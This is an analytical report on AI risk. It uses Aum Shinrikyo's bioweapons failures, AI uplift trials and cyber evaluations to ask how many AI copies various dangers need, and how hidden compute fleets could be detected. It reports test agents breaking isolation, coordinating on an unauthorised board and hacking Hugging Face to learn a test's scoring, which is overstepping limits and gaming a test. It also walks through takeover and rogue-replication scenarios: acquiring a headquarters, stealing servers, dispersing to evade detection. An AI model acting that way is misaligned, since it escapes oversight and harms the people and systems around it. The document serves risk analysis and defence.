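The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known non-state biological weapons programme. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with its members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on the same research. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

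The cult carried out several biological attacks, but none appears to have harmed anyone. Its chemical weapons did kill people, most famously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bleek thinks tacit knowledge matters less for chemical weapons than for biological ones.

Many of the failures were management failures. The programme's head had little practical experience of the work he supervised. The cult started mass production without evidence that its material was dangerous. It avoided legitimate suppliers because the police might trace a purchase, and in 1990 it dismantled its facilities after three leaders were arrested over a land deal. It also kept starting other projects, including a search for uranium and research into machines that could cause earthquakes.

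Aum had thousands of members but could trust very few of them. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while others worked in the production facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes from Aum's failure that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be far harder than many have claimed. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but thinks Aum failed as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and future groups may be less inept.

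An expert AI could have supplied the missing knowledge, pointed out that Aum hadn't tested its material, and kept the programme to one plan, without anyone new joining the inner circle. It couldn't have supplied the materials or the practical experience. Bleek also thinks that if Aum had solved any one of its problems, several others would probably still have stopped it. Its leader might not have taken advice, either. He concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

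State programmes have had far more people to draw on. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, and the state could train them, supply them and give them years to test their work. A few AI copies would have replaced only a small part of that workforce. Employing so many people also made the programme harder to keep secret, and in 1989 a senior scientist defected and told the British about it. Copies would reduce the risk of defection only if they replaced a large share of the staff, including those who did the physical work.

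### How a copy compares with a recruit

The clearest advantage of a copy is secrecy. A group looking for experts has to approach strangers, any of whom might inform on it. If it runs a model on its own hardware instead, it can get help without telling anyone outside the group.

This advantage mostly disappears if the group uses a commercial service, because the provider can monitor what its customers ask. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported five cases of researchers in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which cites the Guardian. Some users had found ways around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests, which was one warning sign. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments,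 so these cases don't prove bad intentions.

A copy also won't back out from fear or demand a larger share of the money. Aum killed a member who wanted to leave, and others found it hard to leave because they had taken part in its crimes. A model may refuse to help, but someone with the weights can often remove that safeguard by fine-tuning.

At the prices used earlier, a brain-like AI that met Byrnes's estimate would cost about $2,200 a year to run, much less than a scientist's salary. That large saving would matter more to a person working alone than to a well-funded group. Aum, for example, had millions of dollars and still couldn't find the right people.

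Copies have a wider range of knowledge than any recruit. On a set of virology questions that include images, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221, according to the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

A recruit is much better than a copy as a source of hands-on skill and materials. A working scientist may bring years of practice, a job in a suitable laboratory and colleagues who can supply things without asking many questions. Aum apparently got some of its material through a sympathiser. A copy can explain a procedure, but somebody in the group still has to carry it out.

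### Novices with AI in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such explanations help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The virus they used was harmless.

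Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

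So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

More than half of the people without AI managed to grow human cells, although experts had expected this to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. AI users had more trouble choosing the right materials for another task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysis found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

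In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They base this on their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not on an experiment.

Better advice will probably help novices more than the mid-2025 models' advice did, but no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The trial compared AI with an internet search, not with a recruit. A trained laboratory biologist would presumably have done much better than 5%, so for a group that could hire one, the mid-2025 models were a poor substitute.

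### Scientists with AI on paper

An exercise in Anthropic's June system card is closer to a comparison with hiring. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant diseases, were each paired with a person skilled at using AI. Each pair used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary plant disease, and independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three teams without a specialist scored higher than all three teams with one.

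The exercise suggests that a team with AI may not need to recruit the right specialist. It doesn't show that AI is better than a specialist, because the specialists had AI too. The evidence is also weak, because if the two kinds of team were equally good, the non-specialists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five.

The gain in speed was more striking. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours. But the teams only had to write plans. In Hong's eight-week trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells only about six days sooner than those without it.

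Another test compared Mythos 5 more directly with the experts a group might hire. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given 57 leading specialists in machine learning for biology a task in analysing and designing RNA sequences. Mythos 5 made better predictions than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. It could use up to one million tokens per attempt. This kind of work is done entirely on a computer, so a copy can completely replace a recruit.

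Mythos 5 was less impressive when Anthropic tested whole weapons plans. Five three-person teams of non-experts said it helped them with most stages, but least with acquisition and production. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model tended to propose complicated designs, its initial assessments were too optimistic, and it made errors that could have ruined a project if no expert had caught them. It was more useful to people who already knew more.

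Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. CB-2 is close to the question in this section. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't reached CB-2. In September, it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". These judgements are weaker evidence than an independent trial would be, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and relied partly on small panels of experts.

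### A network attack on a small budget

A computer attack needs no laboratory, so a hired expert has less of an advantage over a copy of an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts in spring 2026 and completing an average of 22 steps.

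AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, counting both input and output. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would need about 6 × 10^18 FLOP to process them, which an H100 running at peak speed could do in under two hours. Mythos Preview may be much larger, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than reading it. Even if these two factors together made the job take a hundred times as long, a server with eight H100s would need about a day.

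Shorter attacks are also cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Those figures are for separate hacking tasks and earlier models, so an attempt on the whole network may well cost more. For comparison, an expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for 20 hours.

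At a success rate of three in ten, an attacker would need three or four attempts on average, but the first failure might alert a real target. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

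An attacker with one server can also get more out of a copy by letting it work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including The Last Ones. Larger token budgets substantially improved results on several of the sets, and newer models usually did better at large budgets. On five of the sets, the paper also examined splitting the same number of tokens among several separate attempts. This helped least with tasks such as programming, where a model changes files as it works and must build on its earlier steps. For that kind of work, a few copies running for a long time may be more useful than many running briefly.

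### Which groups gain the most

The size of the gain depends on what else a group lacks. The numbers in this table are invented, and assume that AI improves only a group's expertise:

| Group | Expertise is good enough, without → with AI | Everything else works | Project succeeds, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 10% → 90% | 1% | 0.1% → 0.9% |
| A group with money and premises but few experts | 10% → 90% | 25% | 2.5% → 22.5% |
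| A state with its own laboratories | 80% → 90% | 80% | 64% → 72% |

In relative terms, the first two gain the most, because their chances rise ninefold while the state's rise by only an eighth. In percentage points, the group in the middle gains by far the most. It resembles Aum, which had buildings, money and willing workers but couldn't safely look for better scientists. A few expert copies would therefore probably make the greatest difference to such a group.

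A person working alone remains unlikely to succeed with a biological weapon, but there are many more such people than states or cults. If 1,000 of them tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to nine. Some already seem to be asking chatbots for help. In 2025, police in India investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used them to learn about making a toxin, though Digi24 notes that it isn't clear whether the answers helped.

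A lone attacker gains more from AI when the target is a weakly defended computer network. If everything else had a 50% chance of working, the same improvement in expertise would raise the chance of success from 5% to 45%. A large criminal group can already hire hackers, so AI would mainly save it money and reduce the number of people who might inform on it.

Some experts are more worried about organisations that already have laboratories and scientists. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told the Guardian that AI amplifies their existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it. This is consistent with the table, where a state is still the most likely to succeed, although such a state would probably have been dangerous without AI too.

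The two kinds of attacker also call for different defences. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), denying a lone attacker information and materials may be enough, while a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Controls on materials would also work against a group like Aum, even if nobody found the server running the AI that advised it.

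## Which dangers need thousands or millions of copies?

Limiting hardware can't prevent harm that a few copies can do, so it is most useful against dangers that need a great many. Fewer dangers belong in that group than one might expect, because a single server can run many copies and some large-scale harms take little work per victim. The table gives rough estimates for three cases:

| Danger | Work needed | H100-equivalents |
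|---|---|---|
| Fraud or propaganda that writes to a million people a day | 2,000 tokens per person per day | About 10 |
| Attacks on 10,000 company networks in a month | 100 million tokens per network | About 25 to 2,500 |
| Labour equal to 1% of the world's working-age population | 12 million copies working around the clock | 1.2 million to 12 million |

The first two rows assume a language model the size of Kimi K2.6. The fraud estimate uses the speed Epoch AI calculated for a busy rack. The attack estimate uses the token budget from AISI's simulated company network, and its upper figure allows for a larger model and inefficient use of the chips. The last row assumes a brain-like AI that needs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s per copy.

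A mass fraud campaign needs many conversations but very little hardware. Its organisers would probably run short of phone numbers, accounts and ways to move money long before they ran short of chips. A broad cyber campaign might need enough hardware for inspectors to notice, or it might fit in a few servers. Only economic dominance clearly needs more hardware than anyone could hide. Military dominance probably does too, since a state would need AI labour throughout its factories and armed forces as well as in weapons design.

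### Outnumbering humanity

In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He defines defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He does not address why the AIs would try, and he assumes that they would coordinate against people.

Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on a single AI far more intelligent than any person, which other writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have imagined. He asks readers to picture a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours, who live on another planet and attack us using only the internet.

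His scenario has four stages:

1. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies because it is profitable, and connect them to businesses, robots and perhaps weapons.
2. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated and hopeless attacks.
3. They acquire a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories without people shutting them down. Human allies could rent it for them, or the AIs could take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work.
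4. From there, they build weapons, break into computer systems and recruit more allies until they can overpower everyone else.

It would take a while to build up enough copies to match the human workforce. By the earlier estimates, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could support 16 million to 160 million copies. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion. Even working around the clock, the copies would supply only about 1% to 13% of the hours those people could work on a 40-hour week. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales have, the copies could match those hours in roughly two to five years. Fewer copies would be enough if each one worked faster or better than a typical person.

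It is harder to judge whether the AIs would coordinate. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they may well have similar aims. Copies that keep learning could develop different aims, and models from rival companies might have little in common. Conflict between powerful AIs might give people more time, but it could also do people a great deal of harm.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder, but argues that even a modest amount of protected property could house a huge population of AIs, and that they could spread across several sites. He also expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars can break out quickly despite warnings. The comparison seems too pessimistic in one respect, because many people in a civil war side with the rebels or expect to gain from their victory, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason to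 resist an AI takeover.

Hardware limits could slow the first stage by keeping the number of AI copies small. Inspectors could easily find the chips, since companies would be running them openly in known data centres. It would be harder to persuade governments to restrict a profitable industry before the AIs had done anything obviously wrong.

### A population that needs no people

An AI that wiped out humanity would also lose the people who run power stations and make replacement chips. Whether an AI with long-term goals would have any reason to kill everyone therefore depends partly on whether it could do those jobs itself.

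In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that an AI might need very little to start building a large robot workforce. He imagines an otherwise empty world with one AI server, a solar cell and a robot that the AI controls remotely. The robot builds a crude second robot from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and so on. Twenty doublings would produce about a million robots.

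Byrnes points out that this story "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end graphics chips to control it in real time. If each copy needs about one gaming card, as he estimates, existing chips could control a very large number of robots. At 100 H100s per copy, the high end of Carlsmith's main range, a million robots would need 100 million H100s, several times as many as companies had bought by the end of 2025.

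Old chips would eventually fail, and the robots would have to make new ones. Byrnes leaves open how few resources it would take to rebuild a chip industry from salvaged materials. Rebuilding it seems much harder than building a second robot, because chip factories depend on extremely pure materials and machines that only a few firms know how to make. The surviving chips would give the AI time to work on the problem, and more copies would help.

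A self-sufficient population of AIs might need only a few copies at the start, even if it eventually needed many. Hardware limits would be a weak defence in that situation because nobody would be left to enforce them.

### Two fleets that already exist

The largest known attack by a group of AI agents took place in July 2026, when some of the agents in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to work out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

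The case is good evidence that hundreds of copies can work together on an attack without a person organising them, which makes Karnofsky's assumption about coordination more plausible. However, the agents weren't trying to take power, and they were running on OpenAI's own hardware, so OpenAI could act to contain them once it understood what had happened. It also isn't clear that the attack needed 700 agents, since AISI found that a single agent could sometimes take over a simulated company network.

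The 1,200 agents may not have needed much hardware. If they had used a model like Kimi K2.6, they could all have run on roughly 20 to 750 H100-equivalents, depending on how much text each had to keep in memory. OpenAI's models may be much larger, but an outsider with a similar fleet could plausibly stay below the illustrative detection limit of 1,000. Detecting the hardware wouldn't have helped in this case, because everybody knew that OpenAI had it. Hugging Face disclosed the 11–13 July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

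Anthropic has a larger fleet, with roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. Running them all at once would take about 470 to 19,000 H100-equivalents on the same assumptions. One company can therefore already find uses for tens of thousands of agents, but some may be idle or doing small tasks, so the count isn't evidence that they can do the work of 30,000 employees. Nor is it evidence that they could run a company, let alone a power grid, without people.

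### Can copies speed up AI research?

A small group would be far more dangerous if its copies could quickly improve the AI itself, either by making it more capable or by finding ways to run more copies on the same chips. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so a group with plenty of AI labour could still be short of chips.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published several papers on this question. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider whether AI could improve rapidly without more hardware. Better software adds research labour by letting the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Progress speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and slows down if it doesn't. They think acceleration is a serious possibility.

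The main objection is that AI researchers would end up waiting for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing. A common formula for the rate of progress is:

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The table shows how much faster research would go if labour grew while computing stayed the same. The equal weights are only an illustration.

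| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 5× | 11× | 16× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | No limit |
| 2 | 30× | 2,600× | No limit |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how easily labour can replace computing, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labour could easily replace computing in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of leading models. With only four companies and about ten years of data, it is hard to tell which version is right. The data also come from human researchers, and thousands of fast AI researchers might choose their experiments differently.

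Experiments would take much less compute with a brain-like AI, but a small group could still run few of them. The group with 16 H100s in the earlier example would need 46 days for each full-sized training run, so it could do about eight a year. Each run would use all 16 chips, leaving none for the 160 copies meant to do the research. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could in principle do the computing for one run in under 40 seconds.

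The small group would do better if it could learn from smaller experiments, as researchers often do. It could run about two a day if each were a hundredth of full size. But some improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, and a change that affects how well an AI learns over many years may be impossible to judge from a short test.

Even so, the group's copies could read other researchers' published work and look for more efficient software, which they could often test without training a new AI. The group would probably improve its system much more slowly than a large company could, but perhaps still faster than governments expect.

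### Growing from few copies to many

A few copies might become many by earning, renting or stealing their way to more hardware, so dangers that need many copies can't be sharply separated from those that need only a few. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers AI agents that escape human control, make money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, and thought that authorities might struggle to shut them down if they spread across hidden clusters of chips. A criminal group could also deliberately use AI agents to make money and run more copies.

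How quickly the copies could multiply depends mainly on what they earn. The same group, with 160 copies on 16 H100s, would have to double almost 13 times to reach a million. If each copy earned ten times its running costs, as in the earlier example, and spent all of it on hardware, the population would grow tenfold a year and reach a million in just under four years.

The copies would struggle to keep earning that much. Large companies could offer the same AI to customers legally, with better chips and without having to hide. Competition would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of running it, leaving little profit to spend on growth. Crime might pay better, but victims and banks would start looking for the culprits. The best time to grow would be soon after the discovery, while few others had the AI and its work was still worth far more than it cost.

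Renting chips is easier than buying them, because the hardware stays in somebody else's data centre. Karnofsky suggests that a rogue AI could recruit a few human allies who would look like an ordinary trading firm renting servers. The cloud provider would still have a customer's name, a payment and a record of how many chips were used. A provider that checked its customers could therefore notice growth that an inspector looking for secret buildings would miss.

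Copies of an AI could steal computing power by breaking into other people's servers, then use each stolen server to break into more. Owners of busy AI chips would probably notice when their own work slowed, although theft from idle or poorly managed machines could go unnoticed for longer. A brain-like AI that ran on one gaming card could spread through ordinary PCs, while one that needed 1,000 closely connected chips could run in far fewer places.

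Better software can also increase the number of copies without any new hardware, and no limit on chip sales would prevent that. At the threefold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for today's models, the same 16 chips would go from running 160 copies to about 1,400 in two years.

So a limit on hardware can make growth slower and riskier for a few copies, but it can't keep them from trying. With an illustrative detection limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents and no improvement in software, the group could grow from 160 copies to 10,000, about six doublings, before it crossed the limit at a single site. It would then need nearly seven more doublings to reach a million. Spreading the copies over many sites would let the group grow further, but each new site adds landlords, suppliers and payments that could expose it.

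### Could large fleets offset a few hostile copies?

If cheap training gives many people access to a capable AI, it also gives governments and large companies better AI and more copies of it, which they might be able to use to protect everyone else.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

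In the paper's simplest example, a large developer, a smaller company and an individual each spend a fixed amount on training while chips and algorithms improve. The large developer reaches a dangerous capability first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large developer has moved further ahead. Real developers have also increased their spending, which widens the gap, but the gap can close at once if a model's weights are published or leaked.

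The lead gives large developers some time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their best models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also want developers to test for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they learn while few others have those capabilities. The time may be short, since Epoch AI found that models on gaming cards lag by about 6 to 12 months.

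The performance effect weakens when a task has a ceiling. Programs could recognise over 99% of handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so later improvements barely mattered and smaller developers caught up. If dangerous projects have a ceiling too, a hostile group might eventually have an AI as good as anyone's for its purposes. A large developer could still use its greater inference compute to run more copies, or faster ones.

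An invented example suggests that a large fleet of defending copies could greatly reduce the damage from cyberattacks without preventing it altogether. Suppose that a hostile group has 50 copies looking for flaws in the world's software, and defenders have a million. If all the copies work at the same speed and every flaw is equally hard to find, the attackers will find a given flaw first only about once in 20,000 cases. But if there are 100,000 flaws, they will still be first to about five of them, and one may be enough to cause serious damage. The defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and many organisations take months to install updates.

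Extra copies help less where defence is inherently harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an AI that is very good at predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker AI helped to design. A million copies could propose vaccines quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that humans also have weaknesses that an attacking AI wouldn't share. If an AI poisoned the atmosphere, people would need enormously expensive shelters, but the AI wouldn't, because it doesn't breathe.

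Byrnes doubts that having better AI would be enough to protect the world, since the ability needed to cause a pandemic doesn't depend on how capable the defenders are. Even if powerful organisations had AIs that did exactly what they asked, they might fail because they couldn't coordinate, because defence was too difficult, or because they didn't try.

Pilz and colleagues disagree with Byrnes less than it seems, because they also accept that some capabilities may favour attackers so heavily that their spread would be an unacceptable risk. They want governments to prepare to restrict those capabilities early. Byrnes's argument is strongest for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people before any defence was ready. It is weaker for computer networks, because companies already have a financial reason to protect their own systems and can deploy a fix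 worldwide within days if they choose to.

Defenders would also have to keep control of their own fleets. A million copies searching for security flaws could do enormous damage if they started to exploit those flaws, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running at one of the companies people would most likely rely on for defence.

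## How large must a fleet of AI copies be before outsiders can detect it?

A fleet of AI copies needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building and staff. Outsiders can search for any of these, and a large enough fleet is very hard to hide. This report has so far used a detection limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents as an illustration. Published research suggests that the real limit is nearer 10,000, and higher if a government is hiding the fleet.

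### How much power a fleet draws

An H100-equivalent draws about 1 kW, including cooling. Epoch AI's estimates for the largest sites support this figure. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, draws 946 MW for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW each. At Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, the figure is about 1.3 kW. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%, but data centres use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the average draw is roughly 0.6 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. Actual H100s are at the top of that range or above it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 of them would draw about 150 MW with their servers and network, or 1.5 kW each.

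At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a fleet's power demand depends on its size and on how much computing each copy needs:

| FLOP/s per copy | 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 kW | 0.1 MW | 100 MW |
| 10^15 | 1 kW | 1 MW | 1 GW |
| 10^17 | 100 kW | 100 MW | 100 GW |

A single H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A large hospital or cold-storage warehouse can draw around 1 MW day and night. A fleet drawing 100 MW approaches the demand of heavy industry such as aluminium smelting. The New Carlisle site, the largest known AI data centre by power, draws about 1 GW. No site comes close to 100 GW, nine times New York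 City's peak demand.

The table assumes chips run at peak speed. Cannell estimates that a single brain-like copy with its own weights could draw up to a megawatt. Today's language models need much less per copy. At the speeds Epoch AI estimated for a busy rack, a million copies of Kimi K2.6 would draw about 16 MW with short prompts and a little over 600 MW with very long ones.

### What satellites can see

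Large data centres are easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. The first lead is usually a news report or company announcement. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre.

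The cooling equipment also indicates a site's size. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches a figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

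As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%. The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and be hard to identify from images. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they can probably find smaller sites. But most of the companies Epoch AI studies aren't trying to hide their sites, and it often starts from their announcements.

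The most detailed analysis of smaller sites comes from Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory. They compared the cooling that sites of different sizes need with the cooling on ordinary buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
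| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs a cooling tower but only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

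Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test, and it was small. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the software might still detect sites in that range, such as those with 4,000 or 5,000 H100-equivalents.

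Thermal images offer another clue, because chips that run constantly keep a building at nearly the same temperature all day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. However, a satellite probably can't tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025), so somebody still has to go inside to check.

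### Electricity records, chip sales and people

Electricity companies can look for customers whose demand is high and barely changes between day and night. With a threshold of 10 MW, the list is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, though the estimate is probably too low, and the list would also include smelters, paper mills and chip factories. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses in the United States alone use similar amounts of power. Outsiders need the electricity company's help to run these searches, which miss owners who generate their own power.

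Sales records can reveal who bought AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the counts are in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's other totals suggest, a cluster of that size could run a million copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

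Sales records are even less likely to expose a small fleet, since 1,000 chips are 0.005% of the total. The records also don't cover the gaming cards that could run a brain-like AI if Byrnes is right. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis.

Network traffic is a weak sign of a large fleet. The heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, where outsiders can't observe it. Copies that produce text send little data. At 35 tokens per second each and about four bytes per token, 1,000 copies produce roughly one megabit per second in total, less than a typical video stream. Agents that download files or control robots would use more, but many ordinary businesses also generate heavy traffic.

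When the physical signs of a data centre are faint, the people involved with it may be the best source of evidence. These include operators, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and often AI researchers. Scher and colleagues propose that investigators interview them and protect whistleblowers. Fewer people are involved with a small site, so fewer could report it.

### Why inference is easier to disperse than training

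Independent copies can run far apart because they don't need the fast network that links the chips in a training run. A million copies running at 10^14 FLOP/s each need about 100 MW, which would be obvious at one site. Spread over 1,000 sites, they need only 0.1 MW at each, and none of the sites would look unusual.

Managing so many sites is difficult, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that a very dispersed network would involve many accomplices. If each of the 1,000 sites needed just two people, the owner would have to trust 2,000.

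Breakdowns also disrupt inference less than training. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think the need for constant hands-on repairs would be a severe obstacle to training a large model in a hidden underwater data centre, and they consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely. A failed inference server stops only the copies running on it, so maintenance probably limits a hidden fleet less than a hidden training run.

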